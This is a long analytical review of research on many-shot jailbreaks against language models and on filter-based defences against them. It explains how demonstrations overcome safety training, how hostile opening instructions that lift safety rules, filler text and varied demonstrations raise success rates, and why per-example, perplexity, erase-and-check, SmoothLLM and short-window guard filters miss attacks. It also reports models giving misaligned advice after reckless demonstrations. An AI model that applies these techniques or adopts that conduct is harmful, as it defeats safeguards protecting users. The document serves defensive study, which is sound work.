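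A single demonstration that doubles the odds is weak evidence, and would move somebody only from 50% to 67%. Many demonstrations together overcome the prior because each one adds the same small amount to the log odds.

In the job prompt, suppose a fair employer would reject half of the well-qualified applicants over fifty, while a discriminatory rule would reject all of them. Each such rejection is then twice as likely under the rule, so it doubles the odds that the decisions follow the rule. Twenty rejections multiply those odds by about a million, but a filter that scores each decision separately can use only the doubling from a single rejection.

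In Anil and colleagues' attack, a single demonstration may be equally weak evidence to the model, but a filter can detect the attack without combining evidence across demonstrations, because the text is openly harmful.

### Arora and colleagues' law

The full law predicts the probability that the model assigns to the next answer. Writing q for the prior probability of the demonstrated task, it is

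P(n) = [q a^(κn+1) + (1−q) b^(κn+1)] / [q a^(κn) + (1−q) b^(κn)]

This is an average of a and b, weighted by how probable each hypothesis has become. It starts near b if q is small and ends near a. The efficiency, κ, is how much of a full update each demonstration produces. If a demonstration is a thousand times more likely under the unwanted hypothesis but κ is 0.1, it roughly doubles the odds of that hypothesis, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2.

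These terms separate two things safety training might do. It might lower q, so that the model starts out further from the harmful behaviour, or it might lower a, so that the model is worse at the behaviour even when the prompt has made the task obvious.

Arora and colleagues first tested this on small models trained from scratch on artificial sequences, drawn equally from five random generators. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the equal proportions in the training data. They then trained the models further on only one generator, to suppress the other four, and used demonstrations to bring the suppressed behaviour back. Small amounts of this further training shifted the prior sharply but left most of the models' knowledge of the suppressed generators intact. Larger models needed more of it before the suppression held. A second method, which trains a model to prefer one output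 over another, damaged that knowledge more but also harmed the behaviour it was meant to favour.

Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer, Meta, trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The trained version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the unsafe hypothesis still became the most probable. They conclude that this training changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task.

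The finding that demonstrations can overcome a lowered prior is well supported, but Arora and colleagues' own fitted values don't quite support the claim that the training merely lowered the prior. On the harmful requests, the value of a was 0.85 before the training and 0.39 after it, so the ceiling seems to have fallen as well. The efficiency term also changed. These values are uncertain because the law fitted the harmful requests poorly, with a typical error of about 19% of the average value, compared with 2% for the personality questions. To avoid using a judge, Arora and colleagues recorded only the probability of a fixed three-word opening that all the harmful answers shared. A model could learn that opening as part of the demonstration format without becoming more likely to write the rest.

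### Where the two accounts differ

The two invented cases give very different curves.

| Demonstrations | Power law (C = 8, α = 0.4) | Bayesian case (million to one, doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 7% | 3% |
| 20 | 9% | 51% |
| 25 | 11% | 97% |
| 256 | 42% | Almost 100% |

Under the power law, the probability climbs slowly for as long as the attacker adds demonstrations. In the Bayesian case, it stays close to zero, rises abruptly and then levels off. Real curves tend to be flat at both ends, but the plain power law can't reproduce the flat part at the low end. Anil and colleagues noticed this and proposed a "bounded" version that levels off there too. Arora and colleagues argue that because the plain power law fails at the low end, the averaging model behind it can't be the real mechanism.

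The accounts also differ on how much protection safety training gives. Suppose it squares the starting probability, say from one in a thousand to one in a million. In the simple Bayesian case, the attacker then needs twice as many demonstrations. In the power-law case, squaring the starting probability doubles C, so the attacker needs 5.7 times as many.

Measurements of fit haven't settled which law is better. When Arora and colleagues fitted the laws to the first 5% of each curve from the artificial data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law. When they used the first 10%, the power law was slightly more accurate. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners. They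 also left out the last tenth of each model's context window, where many models got worse, so none of the laws should be trusted up to the limit.

A later account combines the two. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the prior odds and the adding up of evidence, but let each new demonstration count for less than the one before:

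log odds after n demonstrations = log prior odds + g n^β

Here g is a constant and β is less than 1. If β is 0.5, the hundredth demonstration adds about a twentieth as much as the first, and squaring the prior odds means the attacker needs four times as many demonstrations. The curve is still S-shaped, but more stretched out than in the simple Bayesian case.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about five personality types or outlooks. They also pushed the model towards or away from each one by adding a vector to its activations, which had the same effect as changing the prior. They fitted the formula on some strengths of this push and tested it on others, where its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula could also predict how many demonstrations it would take for the model's behaviour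 to switch. This account is the most convincing of the three for short answers, but nobody has shown that it works as well for long harmful ones.

Later demonstrations might count for less because they repeat what earlier ones have shown. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a similar sum by subtracting a penalty for each pair of harmful demonstrations that resemble each other. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, harmful text demonstrations from a single category produced a success rate of 26%, and the same number spread over eight categories produced 42%, which agrees with Anil and colleagues' result on topics. Harmless demonstrations counted as evidence against a harmful answer. When only a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, the success rate was 12%, barely above the 11% without any.

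### Newer models

Attack success rates on more recent large models are mostly well below those on Claude 2.0. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, attribute the attack to a gradual drift in the model's activations. Without the defence they propose, the attack succeeded on HarmBench 63.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but 10.2% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 demonstrations, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3.

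The number of demonstrations behind some of these figures is unclear. Chen and colleagues give 32 for the HarmBench results, but elsewhere they say the same Llama result used 64 and describe the Qwen figure as the peak of a rise between 32 and 256. If GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested with only 32 demonstrations, their low rates are weak evidence of how they would respond to hundreds. Claude 2.0's rate was also low, at 4–18%, after 32 demonstrations in Anil and colleagues' main test.

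Anil and colleagues reported in the blog post accompanying their paper that they had briefed other AI companies before publishing and that Anthropic had already put some protections in place. A low rate of harmful answers today could therefore come from a better-trained model, a filter in front of it, or both.

Zhang and colleagues found that recent models can still be susceptible. As the number of harmful text demonstrations rose from 0 to 12, the success rate rose from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5. These demonstrations also contained small changes designed to make them more effective, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for the plain attack. But the steady rise is still what we would expect if demonstrations act as accumulating evidence.

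The published evidence on the strongest models of mid-2026 is less specific. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers many kinds of attack and counts one as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, so an attack that worked half the time would not count. Its testers found numerous universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), plain many-shot prompts with 256 demonstrations scored 0% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because OpenAI's safety filters blocked them before they reached the model. The filters worked against openly harmful demonstrations, but the result doesn't show how the model would have answered.

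## Do the demonstrations themselves have to be harmful?

In the many-shot attacks described so far, the demonstrations were openly harmful, so checking any one of them could in principle catch the attack. If harmless text worked just as well, that check would find nothing. It would also be less clear that the model was learning a harmful task from the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the demonstrations have to be harmful, using Llama and Qwen models and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on context length and little on content, but their results support a narrower claim.

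### Harmful, harmless and meaningless text

Kim and colleagues took harmful demonstrations from public safety datasets and harmless ones from a large collection of ordinary questions with helpful answers. Each averaged about 250 tokens, so 512 of them filled the context. They used Paul Graham's essays for prose and Lorem ipsum, a scrambled Latin placeholder text, for meaningless text. The table shows success rates on Llama-3.1-70B, and its lengths are approximate. Every prompt began with the same instruction and ended with one of the same 50 harmful questions.

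| Text before the final question | 500 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs | 49% | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half harmless pairs | 93% | 2% | 2% | 68% |
| Harmless pairs | 90% | 45% | 1% | 33% |
| Meaningless pairs | 25% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Essays | 3% | 91% | 47% | 15% |
| Meaningless prose | 2% | 56% | 28% | 95% |

Demonstrations don't have to be harmful to help an attack. One attack succeeded about 3% of the time without any demonstration pairs, 90% with two harmless pairs, and only 49% with two harmful pairs.

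But texts of the same length give very different results, which suggests that length isn't the main cause. The rates range from 2% to 93% at 500 tokens and from 15% to 95% at 128,000 tokens.

The best evidence that length matters comes from harmful demonstrations of different sizes. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks with 128 demonstrations succeeded 92% of the time when the demonstrations averaged about 1,000 tokens and filled the context, but only 4% of the time when they averaged 250 tokens and 2% when they averaged 64. Prompts that filled the context succeeded 64–92% of the time, whether they held 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations. For this model, total length clearly mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Since all of these demonstrations were harmful, the results don't show that content matters little.

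Longer prompts also did not always work better. With question-and-answer pairs, success on the 70B model peaked after a few demonstrations, fell almost to zero, then jumped at the end of the range. With prose, the first peak usually came later, between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Neither the power law nor a steady accumulation of evidence predicts such a curve.

The final jump needs particular caution because it came between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, near the limit of the context window, where Arora and colleagues had found that many models perform worse. It also didn't happen in every model. When harmful pairs filled the context, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B, 87% on Qwen2.5-7B and 14% on Qwen2.5-14B, but at most 4% on the other three main models.

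The judge may have inflated some of these rates by counting confused replies that neither refused nor helped as successes. Its instructions focused on whether the model had accepted or refused the request, and Kim and colleagues checked its accuracy on question-and-answer pairs from existing datasets, not on replies to very long prompts.

### Why harmless pairs sometimes worked better

Kim and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that harmless pairs beat harmful ones at every length on the Llama models. On the 70B model, harmful pairs did much better at 128,000 tokens, and on Llama-3.2-3B, two harmful pairs succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 10% for two harmless ones. The claim fits Llama-3.1-8B best, where harmful pairs never got above 10%, while harmless pairs reached 22% and essays reached 44%.

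Meta's training may explain part of this. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported making Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot attacks. They also found that harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones on the 8B model before Meta trained it to follow instructions. The finished model may therefore have learned to refuse after a run of harmful answers. If so, harmless text is more effective only because the training didn't cover it.

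Harmless pairs may also set a pattern of never refusing. The results at 500 tokens support this, since harmless pairs with helpful answers did far better than meaningless pairs or prose. But it can't be the whole explanation, because essays contain no answers and still reached 91% at 8,000 tokens.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, benign demonstrations made harmful answers less likely. The two sets of experiments may have used different kinds of benign demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as reinforcing safe behaviour, for example by refusing, whereas the harmless pairs in the Llama tests showed an assistant answering ordinary questions. Unlike a correct translation, a refusal gives the model some information about how to treat a harmful request.

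Kim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters off, and their results also suggest that length is not the main cause. The attack succeeded about 13% of the time with no demonstrations and 31% with 512 different harmful ones. It succeeded 3% of the time when one harmless pair was repeated 512 times, and 1% when one harmful pair was repeated as often. In this model, a long context made the attack less likely to work unless the demonstrations were varied.

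### The instruction at the top of the prompt

All the Llama and Qwen figures above come from prompts that opened with a hostile instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. Kim and colleagues first compared this instruction with a neutral one to be a helpful chatbot and with a more aggressive jailbreak, then chose it for the main experiments because it showed the rise, fall and final jump most clearly.

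They tried the neutral instruction only with harmful demonstrations, so the study doesn't show whether harmless or meaningless text would have worked without the hostile instruction. In the runs with the neutral instruction, success on Llama-3.1-70B stayed at or below 6% up to 64,000 tokens, then jumped to 78% at 128,000.

This limits what we can learn from the study about distributed patterns. The essays contained no instruction to do anything harmful. The prompt opened with an instruction to ignore the model's rules and ended with a harmful question, and the essays somehow made the model more likely to comply with both. This is a serious weakness, but the harmless demonstrations didn't jointly set a harmful task, and a defender could still find the harm in the instruction or the question.

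### Length without a hostile instruction

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, come closer to testing length alone. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to each task in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that a model carries out with simulated tools, such as a search engine. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, with no instruction to ignore safety rules.

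Random padding changed how often models refused, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks throughout.

A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more dangerous, because padding also made models less capable. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most worrying case, since it kept most of its ability. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks. Its refusals then jumped as the prompt approached its context limit.

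These results aren't directly comparable with the filler experiments, because the padding in the main tests came after the task instead of before it. When Hadeliya and colleagues put it before the task, the performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast declined more slowly. The researchers also ran most of the models through an outside service that may have added its own safety filters. Still, refusals fell in only some of the models, which suggests that length doesn't reliably weaken safety training.

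### The disagreement about topics

Anil and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations on varied topics worked much better than demonstrations on a single topic that didn't match the final question's. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for variety. When they filled the context of Llama-3.1-70B with demonstrations on a single topic, the success rate ranged from 43% for discrimination to 100% for criminal activity, compared with 85% for their mixed set.

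Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the demonstrations explains the difference. Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a model that hadn't been trained to avoid harm, so the examples were new, whereas Kim and colleagues used public datasets. If an attack needs harmful patterns that are new to the target model, public examples would be less effective.

This is plausible, but their comparison has other problems. They filled out the single-topic sets with questions from other datasets and had an uncensored model write the answers. By their own explanation, those answers should have made the single-topic sets stronger, which could have hidden a benefit from variety. The single-topic demonstrations were also about half as long as those in the mixed set.

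The studies also differed in their final questions. Anil and colleagues left the final question's topic out of the demonstrations, so the model had to generalise to a new one. Kim and colleagues used the same 50 questions with every set of demonstrations, so some questions may have matched the demonstrations' topics. Varied demonstrations also have less to add when a hostile instruction already covers every topic.

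The wider disagreement arises partly because the teams measured different things. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues found that the probability of fixed harmful answers rose steadily with more demonstrations, while the attack's success rate stayed near zero. Probabilities can therefore rise smoothly, as in the results behind the power law, even when the attack hardly ever works.

On balance, the evidence favours Anil and colleagues' finding that variety matters. They isolated the effect of variety more cleanly, and Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in all seven models they tested.

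### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

So far, the final question has usually been a harmful request. In emergent misalignment, a model exposed to one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first found this effect after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues then produced it with demonstrations alone (*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*). They explain it as a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

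Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied what triggers the effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight demonstrations in which an assistant offered reckless financial advice, then asked it one of 64 questions on subjects including wishes, philosophy and creative writing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

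Gemini gave misaligned answers 31% of the time after the financial advice and 32% after similar demonstrations about extreme sports, averaged over ten sets of demonstrations for each subject. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, health, crime or physical danger, the rates were still 29% and 31%. In one case, someone who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for help, and Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each answer found similar rates.

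The model generalises from the demonstrations to something like a reckless character, so it can give reckless advice about loneliness even though no single piece of financial advice sets that task. But each demonstration is bad advice on its face, so a filter could notice a problem without identifying that character.

The demonstrations don't all have to be dangerous. Liu and colleagues also used demonstrations that stated false beliefs, as a non-harmful comparison. These produced misaligned answers about 16% of the time in Gemini and 13% in Grok 4.1. A filter for dangerous content alone might miss such demonstrations, although a fact-checker could still spot each false answer individually.

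### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

The same bad advice had almost no effect when Liu and colleagues removed the questions it had answered and presented it, word for word, as documents for the model to consult. Misaligned answers fell from 31% to 0.6% for finance and from 32% to 0.8% for sports.

That change removed several things at once, so they took one set of financial advice and presented it in different ways.

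| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 38% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 1% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 4% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68% |

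The question-and-answer layout isn't enough by itself, and documents can have a large effect if the prompt asks the model to imitate them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect requires the model to treat the advice as behaviour to continue. Ordinary demonstrations implicitly cue this because they end with an unanswered question for the model to answer in the same way.

A request to continue isn't sufficient either. Liu and colleagues wrote sensible advice on the same subjects as the harmful advice and within two words of its length. With the request to continue, the harmful documents produced misaligned answers to 54% of the unrelated questions, while the sensible documents produced none. Content and framing therefore both mattered, and neither had much effect alone.

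A description can also supply the harmful content. When Liu and colleagues replaced the examples with a description of a misaligned persona, Gemini gave misaligned answers 69% of the time in the finance test and 42% in the sports test. This may help explain why harmless essays worked in the Llama experiments. The hostile instruction could have supplied the harmful behaviour, and the essays may only have made the model more likely to adopt it.

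For some models, the effect depends on who appears to have written the advice. Liu and colleagues placed it either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a tool, such as a search, and asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini did so in both cases. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35% of the time when the financial advice came from the assistant, but only 1% when it came from a tool. Without the request to continue, neither model gave misaligned answers more than 5% of the time.

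Many models don't reliably show this effect. On the financial advice, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after ordinary demonstrations, and Kimi K2.5 less than 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, though Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each of them per condition. Various smaller open models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 demonstrations.

More demonstrations didn't make misaligned answers more common either. With two to eight pieces of financial advice in the prompt, Gemini gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. With 64, the rate was 8%, as Gemini refused more often. Liu and colleagues ran this test with only one set of demonstrations, so the decline could come from the number of demonstrations, the length of the prompt or the particular ones they added.

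### Content, framing and length

Liu and colleagues separate content from framing most convincingly, because they changed each while holding the other fixed and also controlled for length. Anil and colleagues isolate one aspect of content, the variety of topics, among demonstrations that were all harmful. Hadeliya and colleagues isolate length and find that it can either increase or decrease refusals.

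Kim and colleagues varied content and length, and both made a difference. But the hostile instruction was present whenever they compared harmful text with harmless text, so they didn't isolate the effect of content or length on an otherwise ordinary prompt.

Demonstrations probably don't need to be harmful to weaken a model's refusals, at least when something else in the prompt is harmful. The evidence so far suggests that demonstrations can set a harmful task by themselves only if their content is harmful, or at least false, and the model treats it as behaviour to continue. None of these four studies tested a prompt like the job applications, where only the pattern across the demonstrations is harmful.

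## Can a filter that reads one example or one token at a time catch the attack?

An example-level filter can catch a standard many-shot attack without being very accurate, because the attacker needs many demonstrations to overcome the model's training and every one has to pass the filter. Suppose a filter catches half of all harmful demonstrations, makes its mistakes independently, and blocks the prompt if it flags any demonstration. The chance that n harmful demonstrations all pass is then 0.5^n, which is 0.4% for 8 demonstrations and about one in 18 billion billion for 64. Even a filter that catches only 5% of harmful demonstrations would stop 96% of attacks that use 64 of them.

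A real filter's mistakes aren't independent, though. If it misses one demonstration about tax fraud, it will probably miss others written in the same style. In the worst case it misses all 64 whenever it misses one, and the attack gets through half the time. Real filters fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

If the final question is openly harmful, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, a filter may be able to catch the attack without reading the demonstrations. But it then has only one chance to do so, so its accuracy on a short text matters much more. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On 256-word texts, the configurations caught between 41% and 92% of the unsafe ones. The configuration that caught 92% also flagged a third of the safe texts, although some of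 these came from benchmarks that deliberately include harmless text that looks harmful.

### The cost for harmless prompts

The same multiplication hurts innocent users. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless demonstrations, the chance that it flags at least one in a harmless prompt with 256 of them is

1 − 0.999^256 ≈ 0.23

So a filter that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless demonstrations blocks nearly a quarter of these prompts. To block only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 25,000.

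A defender can fix much of this by blocking a prompt only after three flags. The share of harmless 256-demonstration prompts blocked then falls from 23% to about 0.2%, again assuming the filter's mistakes are independent. An attack with 64 harmful demonstrations would still produce about 32 flags if the filter catches half of them.

Counting harmful examples doesn't help when the demonstrations contain them for a good reason. Suppose someone wants a model to moderate a forum and gives it 200 comments, each labelled "allowed" or "hateful". If half are hateful, a filter can correctly identify all 100 and still be wrong to block the prompt. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers' usage policies generally allow requests like this. Under OpenAI's rules, for instance, its models should translate, summarise or classify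 harmful text as long as they add no significant new information.

The filter could score only the demonstrations' outputs, since the label "hateful" is harmless. That would work for the forum, but not for a translator whose demonstrations turn hateful comments from one language into another. To tell that translator from an attacker, a filter has to consider how each output relates to its input, and perhaps what the whole prompt is for.

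### A case where the filter must fail

So far the filter has had something to find in each demonstration. A small invented case shows what happens when it doesn't.

A prompt has two demonstrations, each marked A or B. The marks differ in harmless prompts (AB or BA) and match in harmful ones (AA or BB), and the two combinations in each class are equally common. Each demonstration is marked A half the time in both classes, so a single demonstration gives no information about whether the prompt is harmful.

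The filter scores each demonstration separately, treats both positions alike, and blocks the prompt if it flags either one. Call the probability that it passes a demonstration with mark A a, and the probability that it passes one with mark B b. A harmless prompt always has one of each, so it passes with probability ab. A harmful prompt has two of the same, so it passes with probability (a² + b²)/2. Because (a − b)² can't be negative,

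a² + b² ≥ 2ab, and therefore (a² + b²)/2 ≥ ab

Harmful prompts pass at least as often as harmless ones, whatever the filter does. The two rates are equal only if a = b, which means the filter ignores the marks. If it responds to them at all, it does worse than random guessing at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The table compares a filter that flags every A with a detector that checks whether the two marks match.

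| Prompt | Class | Filter that flags every A | Detector that compares the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Harmless | Blocks | Passes |
| BA | Harmless | Blocks | Passes |
| AA | Harmful | Blocks | Blocks |
| BB | Harmful | Passes | Blocks |

The filter blocks all the harmless prompts and half the harmful ones, while the detector classifies every prompt correctly. More training data or a larger model would not fix the filter, because the information it needs isn't in any single demonstration.

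This result depends on which class is harmful. If AB and BA were the harmful prompts, the filter that flags every A would block all of them and only half the harmless ones. It would do better because the rule "block if any demonstration is flagged" already makes weak use of the context by checking whether an A appears anywhere in the prompt. In the original case, the defender could even classify every prompt correctly by flagging every A and blocking prompts with zero or two flags. But that rule compares the demonstrations, and the defender has to know the pattern in advance to choose it.

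The job prompt is a little easier to catch than this, because a discriminatory employer might reject all 20 well-qualified applicants over fifty, while a fair one would reject about 10. A filter that blocks any prompt containing such a rejection would block nearly every prompt from either employer. Counting the rejections would distinguish the two employers. However, a defender would count rejections of older applicants only after suspecting age discrimination, and the same decisions could follow a hidden rule about postcodes, surnames or gaps in employment.

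### Filters that look for strange text

Many of the first filters for attacks on language models looked for traces of one kind of attack rather than for harm. In this attack, a program searches for a nonsense string that makes the model comply and adds it to the end of a harmful request. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

Such strings have a high perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

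log perplexity = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)] / n

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the token at position i after processing the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Ordinary prose scores far lower, because each word makes some next words much more likely than others.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters. One scores the whole prompt, and the other scores it in windows of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity is too high. Both caught nearly every GCG prompt on five models, but they also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that discards whatever it flags.

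These perplexity filters are a poor match for many-shot attacks because of how their threshold was chosen. It was set at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that all of those requests would pass. The filters are meant to detect nonsense strings, not fluent requests for something dangerous. Harmful demonstrations are usually fluent too, and a long run of them in one format may even have a lower perplexity than ordinary prose, since the labels and the structure of the answers become easy to predict.

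Long prompts cause trouble for both versions of the filter. Twenty strange tokens hardly change the average over a prompt of 70,000 tokens. The windowed filter avoids that problem, but it has to check 7,000 windows in such a prompt, and a single odd product code or misspelled name in any of them could trigger a false alarm.

Chen and colleagues, who proposed defending a model with one safe demonstration, tested a perplexity filter on many-shot prompts for comparison. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two sets of harmful requests.

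| Model | Requests | No defence | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HarmBench | 63.5% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AdvBench | 43.5% | 39.0% |

The filter stopped about one successful attack in ten. This is the most direct evidence on a token-level filter, and it matches what we would expect from the method. However, the demonstrations were openly harmful, so they didn't involve distributed patterns.

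Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found an even clearer result with other fluent attacks, such as role-play and invented scenarios. Their perplexity detector flagged nothing in 3,000 checks, although the attack succeeded in 346 of them. These checks covered only 100 distinct prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds.

### Erasing part of the prompt

Erase-and-check also targets added strings, but it comes with a proof. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with an ordinary safety filter that can recognise a harmful request on its own. Their procedure works as follows when the attacker adds text to the end of a prompt:

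1. Check the whole prompt with the safety filter.
2. Erase the last token and check what remains.
3. Repeat this until d tokens are gone.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If the attacker added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure catches the attack whenever the filter would catch the original request alone. With Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure was guaranteed to detect 92% of harmful requests, and it still let through 97% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens.

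In a many-shot attack, the extra text comes before the final question and is much longer. With 64 demonstrations of 340 tokens each, the defender would have to erase nearly 22,000 tokens. Kumar and colleagues have a version for text inserted anywhere in the prompt, but the number of checks grows with the length of the prompt multiplied by the longest insertion it covers, which here would mean nearly 500 million checks. A defender who knows where the final question starts could run only the useful check, on the question alone.

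The guarantee also depends on the harm surviving in one of the shortened versions, as a harmful question does when the harmless padding before it is erased. But if the harm comes from the combination of demonstrations, erasing some of them removes evidence, so a filter that can't recognise the discriminatory pattern in forty job decisions won't find it more easily in thirty.

Pratap and colleagues erased 10%, 30% and 50% of the text in each of their fluent prompts. In all 1,800 runs, the safety filter gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a prompt, so erasing more text never exposed a request it had missed. The attack succeeded 13.2% of the time on average, compared with 13.3% without a defence.

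### Changing characters and taking a vote

Another early defence, *SmoothLLM* (2023), relies on nonsense strings being fragile. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy and goes with the majority. In its experiments, changing 10% of the characters in a GCG string reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for two of the three kinds of change tested.

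The vote makes a defence much more reliable if it usually works. If the random changes break the attack in 80% of copies, they break it in at least half of ten copies 99% of the time. But if they break it in only 20% of copies, that figure falls to 3%, so voting makes a weak defence even less reliable.

The defence depends on how easily the attack breaks. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that the original method's guarantee assumes a number k such that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. A fluent demonstration has no obvious k. Changing 10% of characters alters about four in ten five-letter words, but a model can usually still understand a sentence with that many typos. It can probably also recognise "rejxct" at the end of a job application. A task set jointly by several demonstrations should be even harder to break, because those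 that remain legible all point to the same task.

The changes could do more damage to harmless prompts. If the demonstrations teach a model to double numbers, a single wrong digit makes an example false.

The fluent attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions* had an average success rate of 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without it. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the defence itself made the model less safe. These results do not test SmoothLLM on many-shot prompts.

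The experiments are good evidence that the defences did little against fluent attacks, but weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm. Erase-and-check can only block a prompt, so it can't make a model more willing to comply. Yet the attack success rate on a DeepSeek model rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. Differences between runs, or something else in the set-up, must therefore be able to move these figures by about ten points.

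### Guard models with short windows

Guard models are better suited to openly harmful demonstrations, because they classify the meaning of a text. But some have short context windows. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 can read 512 tokens at once, whereas the model it protects may accept hundreds of thousands, according to *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A service can give the guard only the text that fits, which leaves most of a many-shot prompt unchecked, or it can split the prompt into segments, score each one and use the highest score.

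Using the highest score means blocking a prompt if any segment looks harmful enough, so the argument about A and B applies to segments too. At 340 tokens per demonstration, a 512-token segment holds one whole demonstration and half of another. If job applications took only 100 tokens each, it would hold five. Even if all five were rejections of well-qualified older applicants, they would multiply the odds of a discriminatory rule by only 32, compared with about a million for all 20. Overlapping segments would help with demonstrations split by a boundary, but each segment would still hold at most five of the 20. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that guard models used in this way can miss a harmful instruction whose parts lie in different segments.

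### When a shorter window works better

A longer window doesn't always help. Chen, Wu and Hu placed a harmful text among harmless passages from Wikipedia and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The average share of harmful texts that the guard models caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful text instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the decline therefore came from the harmless text rather than from length itself.

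This matters for attacks that put a harmful question after harmless filler. When the harmful text came at the very end of a user prompt, detection fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768. A service that gave the guard model only the final question would avoid this problem.

Part of the explanation may be that harmful text can receive less attention when there is more text around it. In the six guard models that Chen, Wu and Hu examined, the attention weight on the harmful text when the models made their decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value as the prompt grew. When they hid everything except the harmful text, detection in long prompts rose from 48% to 70%. When they showed the models an equal amount of harmless text instead, the models still flagged 24% of the prompts. Some of the successful detections in long prompts may therefore have been triggered by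 harmless text.

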